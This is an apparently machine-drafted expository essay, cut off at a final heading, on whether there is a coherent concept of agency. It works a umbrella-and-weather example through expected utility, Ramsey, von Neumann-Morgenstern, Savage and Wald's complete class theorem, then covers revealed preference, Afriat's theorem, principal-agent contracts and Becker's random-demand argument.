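# Is There a Coherent Concept of Agency? What Statistics, Decision Theory, Economics, Game Theory and Learning Theory Say

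## What is being asked, and the basic terms

In the broadest technical sense, an agent is something that chooses among options. Statisticians, decision theorists, economists, game theorists and machine learning researchers have mathematical descriptions of agents, such as a doctor choosing a treatment based on trial results, a household dividing its budget, a bidder in an auction, or a program that learns a game by playing it. Researchers disagree about whether these descriptions amount to a single understood concept of agency.

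On 17 February 2026 Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, published a short post titled *We are confused about agency*. People in "agent foundations", a research programme that developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and studies the mathematics of goal-directed systems, often use this phrase to argue for delaying advanced AI until that mathematics exists. Wyeth thinks they overstate their case. He points out that statistics, decision theory, economics, game theory, learning theory and several neighbouring fields already describe agency and share powerful concepts such as probability. He also makes a stronger claim, with about 65% confidence, that "confused" is the wrong kind of word altogether.

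That is a modest number, leaving roughly one chance in three that the phrase is right. Wyeth also concedes that he has not yet studied all the fields deeply enough to see the connections clearly, though he thinks one person could. He says he writes posts partly to change his own mind, and that the discussion afterwards often changes it again. So his claim is best read as a conjecture about what someone would find by comparing the literatures.

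### Ignorance and confusion

The dispute depends on what "confused" means. Researchers can understand a question without knowing its answer. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) is a long preprint comparing game theory with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. It lists thirteen open problems. One is to find which restrictions keep games tractable when three or more players compete for a fixed total payoff. Everyone working on it knows what a player and a payoff are, but they lack a theorem that identifies those restrictions.

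Confusion is worse, because it means lacking the concepts needed to pose the question. Wyeth takes this to be roughly the view of John Wentworth, another agent-foundations researcher, and admits to some confusions of this sort himself. His example is corrigibility, the property of a system that lets others correct it. It is unclear what it would mean for a system to allow this reliably, so one has to decide what to calculate before calculating anything. Wyeth advises naming such confusions one at a time instead of calling the whole subject confused.

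Some people who use the phrase mean something less drastic. Richard Ngo, replying to the post, said that the theory of agency already has a paradigm, expected utility maximisation, but that it has enough anomalies to suggest a much better one can be found. On this reading, a field can have working concepts and still be confused if those concepts are due for replacement. Another commenter noted that a nuclear engineer can predict a power plant's output and likely failures, and wanted the same clarity about designing agents. Wyeth did not object to this wish but doubted that "confused about agency" conveys it. He is probably right, since someone could understand every concept clearly and still be unable to build an agent to specification.

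The word "we" is also ambiguous. If it means the public, the remedy is teaching. Wyeth thinks the speakers usually mean everyone, including specialists. That is the reading that would matter here, but it is also the hardest to support, because a speaker would have to know the specialists' work well enough to say that none of them has the concepts.

### Four things a "coherent concept" could be

Someone who settles all that still has to say what would count as success. The most demanding standard is a single definition, a set of conditions that every agent meets and nothing else does. One commenter tested the idea by asking Wyeth which items on a long list were agents: a thermostat, the membrane of a bacterium, an ant swarm, a dog, Amazon, the United Kingdom, evolution by natural selection. Such a definition would have to classify each item as an agent or not.

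A weaker claim is that these fields share a mathematical core, in which anything that chooses is described by its options, beliefs, preferences, and a rule that turns these into a choice. This could be true even if no definition separates agents from non-agents, because the mathematics might fit a thermostat and a dog equally well and leave open whether both are agents.

A cluster concept is weaker still. Its cases would overlap in many features, such as learning and planning, but no feature would be common to all of them, and the concept would have no sharp boundary. A reply to the list of examples took this view and did not expect a sharp definition to be possible or necessary. Biologists manage with concepts like this, so being a cluster need not be a defect.

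Finally, "agency" might be one word for unrelated things, since it is also used outside mathematics. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, draw on anthropology and sociology to contest an assumption they find across decades of AI research, that agency is purely a property of an individual. If sociologists and AI researchers are talking about different phenomena, no theorem will unify them, and this would not be a failure of the theorems.

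People often argue past each other because they have not said which of these they want. A reader of the post *Agency is not a natural kind* made this complaint about the term "natural kind", which in philosophy means a category that marks a real division in nature. If a concept only has to be useful within science to qualify, agency does about as well as many concepts in biology. Agency may fail a stricter standard, but the same argument might then rule out much of biology too.

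### The basic terms, through one example

Someone going for a walk must decide whether to take an umbrella. The example adapts one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. There are two acts and two possible weather states, and each combination gets a number for how well it suits the walker.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 7 |
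| Go without | 0 | 10 |

The walker is the agent, which here means only whatever a theorist models as choosing among options. The environment is everything the theorist places outside the agent, in this case the sky and the street. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations. The numbers in the table are utilities, and the function that assigns them to outcomes is the utility function.

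Suppose the chance of rain is 40%, and that carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 7 whether or not it rains. Going without it gives an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. Under expected utility theory, the walker should choose the act with the higher expected utility, so she should take the umbrella. If the chance of rain is p, going without has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p), which equals 7 when p is 0.3. She should therefore go without the umbrella when the chance of rain is below 30%.

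The sizes of the utilities matter, as well as their order. If the umbrella's value falls from 7 to 5, the walker still ranks being dry and unencumbered first, dry with an umbrella second, and wet last. But at a 40% chance of rain, carrying the umbrella now scores 5 and leaving it scores 6, so the walker leaves it. The original 7 means that the walker finds carrying the umbrella exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Doubling every original utility and adding three changes the scores at a 40% chance of rain to 17 for carrying the umbrella and 15 for leaving it, but the walker's choice still changes at a 30% chance of rain.

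Suppose the walker also has a barometer that is right 85% of the time, whether or not it rains. The walker's 40% is the prior, the probability held before seeing the data. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, raises it to about 79% if the barometer indicates rain and lowers it to about 10.5% if it indicates dry weather. These figures fall on opposite sides of the 30% mark, so the reading is worth having.

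A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history of observations and actions. In this problem the history is a single barometer reading, so there are four policies that don't randomise. Always taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 7, and never taking it has 6. Taking it only when the barometer indicates rain has 8.11. Taking it only when the barometer doesn't indicate rain has 4.89, which is worse than either policy that ignores the barometer.

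The arithmetic is the same whatever the numbers stand for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theorists today usually take utility as a measure of preference, while the classical utilitarians took it as pleasure and the philosopher John Broome takes it as objective betterness. Probability may be a person's degree of belief, an objective chance, or the confidence that the evidence warrants. Some theorists use the formula to say how people ought to choose, and others use it to describe or predict how they do choose. Two fields can therefore use the same equation and disagree about what it is for, so a shared formula is weaker evidence of a shared concept than it seems.

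The theory also requires very little of the walker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the normative version as a minimal account of rationality, which covers how beliefs, desires and choices fit together but not which values are appropriate. A walker who enjoys getting soaked could therefore satisfy it perfectly. Even these minimal requirements are contested. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rival theories, lists challenges that include goods that resist comparison, probabilities too vague to express as a single number, and aversion to risk.

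The walker also doesn't have to learn, persist over time or have a body. One commenter on Wyeth's post, however, reserved the word "agency" for things that maintain themselves and set their own goals. Much of the dispute is about what an agent needs beyond the capacity to choose.

The line between agent and environment is also an assumption. It seems harmless in the example, but the walker is made of the same matter as the street. The reference page *Embedded Agency* observes that much basic theory assumes a separation between the agent and the things it has beliefs about. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski set out this problem in a series of the same name.

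### How strong a link between theories has to be

If the fields share a core, it should be possible to show this with more than similar-looking equations. Garrido-Merchán grades links between two models into three strengths, based on whether a map between them preserves how well every policy does, and therefore the solutions.

In an identity, two terms name the same object, so relating them requires only translation, not a proof. A game theorist can treat the walk as a one-player game in which the weather is a move by chance, and calls a complete plan for that game a pure strategy. A reinforcement learning researcher calls the same plan a deterministic policy.

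A reduction links two different models through a theorem that turns solutions of one into solutions of the other. The walker cannot see the coming weather, but one can replace the hidden weather with the walker's current probability of rain, which is 40% before the barometer reading and 79% or 10.5% after it, and treat that probability as the state of a new problem in which nothing is hidden. A theorem that Garrido-Merchán traces to Karl Johan Åström's work of 1965 guarantees that the best achievable value is the same in both problems, and that a best policy for the new problem supplies a best policy for the old one. The new problem can be much harder to compute, because it replaces two kinds of weather with a continuum of possible probabilities.

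An analogy is a similarity of form that fails under some condition. For example, two people who share an umbrella might each treat the risk of finding it gone like the weather, with a fixed chance of, say, one in five. This is correct while the other person's habits stay fixed. Once both adjust to each other, the chance changes as they learn, and the best policy for last week's chance may be a poor one today. In Garrido-Merchán's similar example, a program learning among other programs faces an ordinary single-agent problem only if the others have stopped learning.

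He devised this scale for two fields, and economics or statistics may not fit it as neatly, but it still seems about right as a rough test of whether fields share structure. If the link between two fields is an identity, they have the same theory, so their agreement should not count as two independent discoveries. Even theories that match perfectly may both leave out something essential to agency.

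### The four positions

Wyeth thinks the existing fields already contain most of the concepts a theory of agency needs, and that the remaining work is largely to connect them. Wentworth, Ngo and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI alignment researcher, hold different versions of the view that central concepts or a better theory are still missing. A third view, which Wyeth also favours and illustrates by comparing agency with life, is that agency is a family of related things with some common principles and many separate mechanisms. A fourth view, which one commenter under the post defended, is that the separation between an agent and the rest of the world is part of the observer's description, so a search for agency independent of any description will end in confusion.

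## The case for a shared concept: consistent choice in statistics and decision theory

Wyeth claims in *We are confused about agency* that several fields share powerful concepts. This is easiest to defend for statistics and decision theory, because both have theorems that lead to the same description of a good chooser, as one that assigns a probability to each state of the world and maximises expected utility. Decision theorists derive this description by requiring a person's choices to be consistent with one another, while statisticians derive it from how well a rule for choosing performs.

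### Beliefs from bets

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote an essay, "Truth and Probability", on how to measure the strength of a belief. The obvious measure is the odds at which someone will bet money on, say, rain, but those odds depend on how much she values the money as well as how likely she thinks rain is. Ten pounds matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Correcting for this requires knowing how much she values each sum, and the natural way to find out is to watch her gamble. But to interpret her gambles, one must already know what probabilities she assigns to the outcomes.

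Ramsey avoided this circularity by starting with a proposition that the person has no stake in, which he called "ethically neutral". A coin landing heads will usually do. Suppose she prefers one prize to another, and doesn't care whether she gets the better prize on heads and the worse one on tails or the other way round. Then she must think heads and tails equally likely, and we can infer this without knowing how much she values either prize. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains that the neutral proposition is then used to measure her preferences, and her preferences are used to measure her other beliefs. If she finds a third prize exactly as good as a coin toss between the first two, its value is halfway between theirs, and further tosses divide the scale more finely.

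Say the better prize scores 10 and the worse one 0. She considers a ticket that gives her the better prize if it rains and the worse one if it stays dry. If she finds this ticket as good as a prize that scores 4, her degree of belief in rain is (4 − 0) / (10 − 0), or 0.4.

A representation theorem proves that choices obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some quantity. The theorems below developed from Ramsey's. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" and offers a new one that does not use ethically neutral propositions.

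Degrees of belief must also be consistent with one another to count as probabilities. Someone who will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry, spends £1.20 to get £1 back whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. By 1929 this kind of consistency had become central for Ramsey. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript to the essay, he gave up his psychological reading of probability and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On this view, the 0.4 is more like part of a description of the person's choices than a measurement of something in her head.

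### Utilities from gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are with fair dice, and derived only the utilities. The options in their theorem, which they proved in 1947, are lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. They assumed four axioms about how an agent ranks lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
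- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: it prefers A to B exactly when it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any lottery C and any p above zero.

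The proof shows how to build the utility function. The walker in the umbrella example has three outcomes to rank. By completeness and transitivity, she can order them from best to worst, and the best is assigned 10 and the worst 0. By continuity, some gamble between those two is as good to her as carrying the umbrella. That gamble gives a 70% chance of the best outcome, which is why carrying the umbrella was originally assigned 7.

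Now she faces a lottery with a 50% chance of the umbrella outcome, a 30% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst. Independence allows her to swap the umbrella outcome for its equivalent gamble without changing what the lottery is worth to her. After the swap, only the best and worst outcomes are left, and her chance of the best is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3, or 65%. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance. On her scale of 0 to 10, 65% is 6.5, which is also the lottery's expected utility. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies all four axioms. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), a formalisation of the result, covers both directions.

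These axioms allow a person with only $1,000 to refuse to stake it on a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble pays $2,000 on average. Her refusal means only that $10,000 has less than five times the utility of $1,000 for her, if having nothing has zero utility. This utility function can't explain why she refused, because the theorist builds it from choices like this one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this when they wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which taking averages is legitimate.

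The axioms rule out a taste for gambling itself, because they treat a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances. The theorem also takes probabilities as given, without explaining where they come from. That hardly matters for dice, but the walker has no given probability of rain.

### Both at once, from choices among acts

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, derived probabilities and utilities together in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started with a set of states of the world, one of which is true, and a set of consequences. An act is any function that assigns a consequence to every state. The only information Savage used about the agent was its ranking of the acts.

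His best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequences whenever it stays dry, the walker's preference between them may depend only on their consequences when it rains. Another axiom separates beliefs from tastes. If she would rather win a prize if it rains than if she draws a red card, she must have the same preference whatever the prize is. This defines what it means for her to think rain more probable than a red card, without using any numbers.

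To get numbers, Savage assumed that the states can be divided very finely. Suppose the world also contains a draw from 100 numbered tickets, and the walker doesn't care which ticket she bets on. If she would rather bet on rain than on 39 of the tickets, but would rather bet on 41 of them than on rain, her probability of rain must be between 0.39 and 0.41. A draw with more tickets would narrow the range. Once every event has a probability, each act is a lottery, and utilities follow much as they do for von Neumann and Morgenstern. If there are finitely many consequences, six axioms are enough to yield exactly one probability function and a utility function that is fixed apart from its zero and unit. Infinitely many consequences require a seventh axiom.

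Savage needed strong assumptions to get this much from a ranking. The fine division of states requires infinitely many of them, so the umbrella table, with its two kinds of weather, doesn't qualify until the tickets are added. The walker must also rank every function from states to consequences, including an act that gets her soaked by rain in every state, even when the weather is dry. And her choice of act must not affect which state is the true one. Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice, challenges that assumption.

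The probability function is unique only if we assume that a consequence is equally good in every state. Suppose the walker's choices fit a 40% chance of rain and the original utilities. They fit a 25% chance of rain just as well if we multiply her utilities in the rain column by 1.6 and those in the dry column by 0.8. Carrying the umbrella still has an expected utility of 7, going without it still has 6, and every other act also keeps its expected utility. Savage's assumption rules out the 25% description, but no choice she could make between acts would rule it out. An observer who says she believes rain is 40% likely is therefore assuming something that even a complete record of her preferences would not establish.

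Savage didn't think people could run their whole lives this way, because they would have to settle on one plan for every contingency until death. He thought no one could plan even a picnic like that. He restricted the theory to "small worlds", in which the agent can list every relevant state and consequence in advance. The agent must first decide which small world to use, and the axioms don't provide a way to make that choice. Ken Binmore's 2007 paper *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* argued that the general problem of rational decision under uncertainty needs an answer from outside Bayesian decision theory.

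### Judging rules by how they perform

Even within a small world, someone might ask why she should care about being consistent. A common answer is that inconsistent people can lose money for certain, like the buyer of the two 60p tickets. *Complete Class*, a post on the foundations of decision theory, makes a good objection. A belief isn't the same as a willingness to bet, and the exploitation happens in imaginary games that differ from the decisions people face. If the walker never meets a bookmaker selling both tickets, it isn't obvious how her inconsistency has harmed her. The post recommends a different foundation, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

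Wald's chooser is a statistician who has to act on data. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, describes the set-up. There is an unknown state θ, and the probability of each possible observation y depends on that state. A decision rule δ gives an action for every y, which makes it a policy for a problem with a single observation. Each action has a loss L in each state. The risk of a rule is its expected loss in a given state:

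R(δ, θ) = sum over y of L(δ(y), θ) × P(y, given θ)

This formula includes probabilities for the data in each state but no prior probabilities for the states themselves, so a rule has a separate risk in each state and no overall score. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and is lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

Suppose the walker now has a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. If she follows it and it rains, she has an 80% chance of carrying the umbrella (utility 7) and a 20% chance of getting soaked (utility 0), so her expected utility is 5.6. If it stays dry, she has an 80% chance of walking without the umbrella (utility 10) and a 20% chance of carrying it (utility 7), so her expected utility is 9.4. The table gives the same calculation for all four rules that don't randomise. It uses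 utilities instead of losses, so higher is better.

| Rule | If it rains | If it stays dry | Average, if rain has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 5.6 | 9.4 | 7.88 |
| Always carry | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Never carry | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 1.4 | 7.6 | 5.12 |

Following the forecast dominates doing the opposite, because it is better in both kinds of weather. The walker can see this without any opinion about the chance of rain. Dominance can't settle the choice among the three remaining rules, because none of them is better than another in both kinds of weather.

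If her prior probability of rain is p, following the forecast scores 9.4 − 3.8p, always carrying scores 7, and never carrying scores 10 − 10p. Never carrying is best when p is below about 10%, following the forecast is best between about 10% and 63%, and always carrying is best above that. Doing the opposite of the forecast is not best for any value of p.

These limits match the walker's original 30% threshold. If her prior is just under 10%, a forecast of rain raises it to just under 30%, so she still leaves the umbrella behind. If it is just over 63%, a forecast of dry weather lowers it only to just over 30%, so she still carries the umbrella. Choosing the best complete rule in advance therefore leads to the same actions as waiting for the forecast, updating, and choosing the best action then. Rougier proves that this holds in general. With ten possible forecasts, the walker can find the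 best of the 1,024 rules by making ten separate choices between two actions, instead of comparing them all.

### The complete class theorem

In the example, the rules that no other rule dominates are exactly the ones that are best under some prior. The complete class theorem generalises this. Rougier's version covers problems with finitely many states, actions and possible observations, and allows randomised rules. In these problems, a rule is admissible if and only if it minimises expected loss for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. A rule that minimises expected loss for some prior is called a Bayes rule. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) gave a broader result in one direction. Under some weak conditions, for any rule that isn't a Bayes rule, there is a Bayes rule that does at least as well in every state.

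A Bayes rule with a positive prior must be admissible. If some other rule were at least as good in every state and better in one, it would also have a better average under that prior, so the first rule would not be a Bayes rule. This can fail when the prior gives some state zero probability. Suppose a walker who is certain of rain can take a good umbrella, worth 7 in either weather, or another worth 7 in rain but only 5 on dry days because it is heavy. She is indifferent between them, so taking the heavy one is a Bayes rule for her prior, even though the good one dominates it.

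The other direction follows from a geometric argument. Each rule can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its utility in rain and its utility in dry weather. Randomising between two rules gives the points on the line joining them, so all the rules together fill a polygon. The admissible rules lie along its upper right edge, which runs from never carrying, through following the forecast, to always carrying. One can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that the whole polygon is on one side of it. The slope of the line gives a rate of exchange between utility in rain and utility in dry weather, and rescaling that rate into two weights that add up to one gives the prior. Between following the forecast and always carrying, for instance, the walker gains 1.4 in rain for every 2.4 she gives up in dry weather. If her prior probability of rain is 2.4/3.8, or about 63%, the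 expected gain equals the expected loss.

*Complete Class* shows why randomising can't be left out, using an example with two states and three actions worth (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2). Neither of the first two actions dominates (2, 2), since each is worse in one state, but no prior makes (2, 2) the best action. Choosing between the first two by a fair coin toss gives an expected 5.5 in each state, which dominates (2, 2).

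An admissible rule may not be sensible. Never carrying an umbrella is admissible, however wet the climate. Rougier also warns that an admissible rule doesn't always beat an inadmissible one. For example, always carrying an umbrella is admissible and doing the opposite of the forecast is not, but on a dry day doing the opposite scores higher, 7.6 to 7.

Statisticians don't treat admissibility as compulsory either. Suppose someone estimates several unknown quantities from one noisy measurement of each, with normally distributed errors of known size. The maximum likelihood estimate of each quantity is its measurement. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that with three or more quantities, another estimator has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true values are. Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, credits Brown with showing that the same holds for a wide family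 of estimators in three or more dimensions. Yet maximum likelihood is still the main method in applied work, according to Rougier. He thinks a statistician can reasonably keep an inadmissible rule while nobody knows which rule beats it, but that defence is weaker here because Stein produced a better rule.

With infinitely many states, the theorem becomes more technical and the case for priors gets weaker. Reporting one noisy measurement as the estimate of a quantity is admissible, but the prior that would justify it is spread evenly over the whole number line, and no real probability distribution can do that. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) recovers an exact match by allowing infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than any ordinary fraction. The match is between priors and a slightly weaker property than admissibility, which requires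 only that no rival rule does better by some fixed margin in every state. The link between good performance and priors can therefore hold in infinite problems, but only with a broader definition of a prior.

### How much the agreement is worth

Savage started from preferences and Wald from performance, and both arrived at a prior plus maximisation. This is good evidence for a shared core, but weaker than two independent discoveries would be, because the two approaches overlap. If the weather and the forecast together count as a single state, "follow the forecast" assigns a consequence to every state, so it is one of Savage's acts. In Garrido-Merchán's terms, that part of the link is an identity. Wald also took the losses as given, so they have to come from elsewhere. *Complete Class*, which rebuilds the theorem from preferences alone, gets them by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem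 within each state. Wald did add a different reason to maximise. A walker who picks a dominated rule could have picked another that does better in some weather and worse in none, and this matters even if no bookmaker is there to exploit her.

The two priors aren't quite the same, however. Savage's walker has one exact probability of rain, because she has ranked an enormous number of acts. Wald's walker has only picked a rule, and if she follows the forecast, any probability from about 10% to 63% fits her choice. She may have no probability in mind at all. If she is cautious and wants the rule with the best worst case, she will always carry the umbrella, just as she would if she put the probability of rain above 63%.

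*Complete Class* gets a more surprising result by replacing the states with people. The same geometry shows that if no change to a group's decision would benefit one member without harming another, the decision maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities. These weights take the place of the prior, but they measure how much each person counts, so they aren't beliefs. According to the post, deriving two things from the same argument doesn't make them the same thing. Whether a set of weights is a belief therefore depends on facts that the theorem doesn't include.

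Some of those facts might be about how the agent works inside, and neither Savage nor Wald placed any condition on that. The walker could work through Bayes' rule each morning, act from habit, or follow the best rule, written by someone else on a card by the door. Her choices would be the same, and so would the prior and utilities that fit them. The effort needed to work out a choice doesn't count either. Rougier assumes in a footnote that the rules he compares take about the same resources to compute, so a rule that needed a century of calculation would be judged on the same terms as the one on the card.

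## The case continued in economics: preferences read off choices

Savage's walker has to rank every possible act, and nobody has ever supplied such a ranking. Economists usually have much less data, such as a record of what a household bought and what the prices were. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from such records. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. The economist can infer this preference without a theory of pleasure and without asking her anything.

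### Purchases that contradict each other

Suppose apples cost £1 and pears cost £2, and the shopper spends £5 on one apple and two pears. Two apples and one pear would have cost £4, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more pears. The next week the prices swap, and she spends £5 on two apples and one pear, although one apple and two pears would have cost £4. Both times she chose the more expensive basket. If she always wants more fruit, no utility function can describe her choices, because it would have to give each basket a higher score than the other.

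Now suppose she buys the same two baskets in the opposite weeks. She pays £4 for two apples and a pear in the first week, and £4 for one apple and two pears in the second. Each time, the other basket would have cost £5. Economists treat what she spent as her budget, so she couldn't afford the other basket in either week. Neither purchase shows which basket she prefers, so the two purchases no longer conflict.

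Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out a conflict between two purchases. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to longer chains of purchases, because a shopper's choices can form a cycle even when no two of them conflict. Suppose she buys an apple for £2 on a day when a pear costs £1 and a plum £3. The next day she buys a pear for £2 when a plum costs £1 and an apple £3. On the third day she buys a plum for £2 when an apple costs £1 and a pear £3. She has chosen an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum, and a plum over an apple.

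### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function and always wants more will avoid such cycles. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state the result in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, some utility function that rises with every good explains a finite list of purchases and prices if and only if the list contains no cycle in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one chosen. The function can also be continuous and concave, meaning that it has no jumps and that a mixture of two baskets is worth at least the average of their utilities. So no finite record of purchases could show that a shopper maximises a utility function that rises with every good but not one that is also continuous and concave.

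The proof shows how to build the function. It gives the purchase in each week t a utility u(t) and a positive number λ(t), which is roughly the value of an extra pound in that week. For every pair of weeks s and t, these numbers must satisfy:

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at week t's prices − amount spent in week t)

If there are no cycles, such numbers always exist, and linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of inequalities, can find them. Each purchase then gives a formula for valuing any basket, and the basket's utility is the lowest of these values. For the shopper whose purchases don't conflict, both utilities can be 0 and both λs can be 1. A basket of a apples and b pears costs a + 2b in the first week and 2a + b in the second, so its utility is the smaller of a + 2b − 4 and 2a + b − 4. Both baskets she bought score 0, and nothing she could have bought for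 £4 in either week scores higher.

Other functions fit her purchases just as well, such as a × b, the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears. But this function ranks some baskets she hasn't had the chance to buy differently from Afriat's. Afriat's function gives eight apples and one pear a value of 6 and three of each a value of 5, while the product gives them 8 and 9. A few purchases therefore leave even the ranking of outcomes partly open, whereas the gambles that von Neumann and Morgenstern use fix everything about the utility function except its zero and unit.

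The assumption that she wants more fruit is also essential. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets maximises her utility whatever she buys. Without some assumption about what she wants, every possible record would be consistent with maximising a utility function, so we would learn nothing about her from the claim that she does.

Beliefs play no part in the theorem, but the goods could be tickets, some paying £1 if it rains and others paying £1 if it stays dry. A basket of tickets assigns a sum of money to each kind of weather, so it is one of Savage's acts. Someone's ticket purchases can avoid cycles and still not fit expected utility. Dziewulski and colleagues credit Echenique and Saito with finding, in 2015, the condition under which purchases fit expected utility with some set of probabilities. Economists can therefore test Savage's description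 on a finite record of purchases, without the complete ranking he required.

Shoppers can also fail the test to different degrees. In 1973 Afriat proposed measuring how much of her budget a shopper must be wasting for her purchases to make sense. The shopper who contradicted herself spent £5 each time when the other basket cost £4, so allowing for 20% waste removes the conflict. The measure doesn't show why she wasted the money. Perhaps comparing prices was too much trouble. Theories of "rational inattention" count that effort as part of the choice.

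### Agents who act for someone else

Economists also use "agent" for a person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, trace this sense to law and economics and distinguish it from the usual one in AI, where an agent is a system that acts to achieve goals. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling used the economic sense to analyse companies, whose owners delegate decisions to managers with interests of their own. In 1979 Bengt Holmström studied what a contract should reward when the principal can observe the result but not the effort.

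Suppose a shop owner hires a salesman to win an order. Without effort he has a 40% chance of success, and with effort he has an 80% chance, but the effort costs him as much as losing 2 units of pay. The owner can't see whether he tries, so she offers a bonus b for winning the order. He will make the effort if

0.8b − 2 ≥ 0.4b

which means the bonus must be at least 5.

If the order is worth 8 to the owner, she may decide not to offer the bonus. With a bonus of 5 she keeps 0.8 × (8 − 5), or 2.4 on average, before paying his fixed wage. With no bonus he doesn't try, and she keeps 0.4 × 8, or 3.2. If she could see his effort, she could pay him 2 for it and keep 4.4. Because she can't, he doesn't make the effort, even though it would add 3.2 to the expected value of the order at a cost of 2. Holmström showed that when the agent dislikes risk, any further evidence about his effort can improve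 the contract. For instance, if neighbouring shops lost orders in the same month, a failure is weaker evidence that he was idle.

The salesman and the owner are the same kind of chooser as the walker. The salesman compares two expected utilities, and so does the owner when she sets the bonus. The new element is their relationship, in which the owner sets some of the salesman's payoffs without seeing everything he does.

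Acting for someone differs from being paid to do so. Benthall and Clark describe an agent who acts for someone else as pursuing a purpose that is meaningful to that person rather than its own goals. The salesman pursues his own goals, and the contract works only by making the owner's success profitable to him. An executor who faithfully carries out a will she dislikes acts for the dead person in the fuller sense, because she does it out of duty. The theory of choice can describe how she weighs that duty, but it doesn't explain what makes her someone's agent.

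### Demand without choosers

A shopper's purchases might contain no cycles even if she was not maximising anything. In 1962 Gary Becker, an economist at Columbia University, gave a reason to think so. He imagined people who spend their whole budget on a randomly chosen combination of goods. Someone with an income of 12 who faces a price of 2 can buy anything from none to 6 units, so the average is 3. If the price rises to 3, the most she can buy is 4 units, and the average falls to 2. People therefore buy less on average when the price rises, even though they still choose at random.

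Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, simulated such people on a spreadsheet, giving each an income of 100. When the price fell from 2 to 1, average purchases rose from about 23 units to 43. But 4 of the 14 people he lists bought less, and one of them cut her purchases from 42 units to 23.

Peck also proves that the crowd's average purchases are those of a person who maximises a utility function. With two goods and every affordable combination equally likely, that function ranks baskets by the quantity of one good multiplied by the quantity of the other. People with £4 each would buy, on average, two apples and one pear in the first week and one apple and two pears in the second. The shopper who passed Afriat's test bought the same amounts, so we can't distinguish her from the average of a crowd of random pickers by her record. The result requires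 a large crowd whose way of picking doesn't change with prices or income. In one of Peck's simulations, the average purchases of ten people violated the weak axiom, but those of fifty people didn't.

A single random picker can also pass if there are few purchases to check. With £5 in both weeks, someone who picks at random has a one in three chance each week of choosing a basket that she could also afford in the other week. She contradicts herself only if this happens in both weeks, which has a one in nine chance. A researcher therefore has to compare real shoppers with random ones before concluding much from a record without contradictions. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used Becker's model as the rival hypothesis.

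Becker meant to defend ordinary economics by showing that its predictions about markets survive even if its account of individuals is wrong. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a blog post, draws the opposite lesson. If budgets produce the result whatever people do, it is odd to keep assuming that they maximise. Economists also use market data to judge how well off people are, on the assumption that purchases reflect preferences, which fails if people choose at random. The post's argument seems right for the law of demand, but it doesn't show that economics can do without choosers altogether. Becker's crowd takes prices as given, and someone has to set them. An essay on Econlib recounts Israel Kirzner's 1962 reply that at least some people in a market must act purposefully for it to reach equilibrium.

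### Traders with no intelligence

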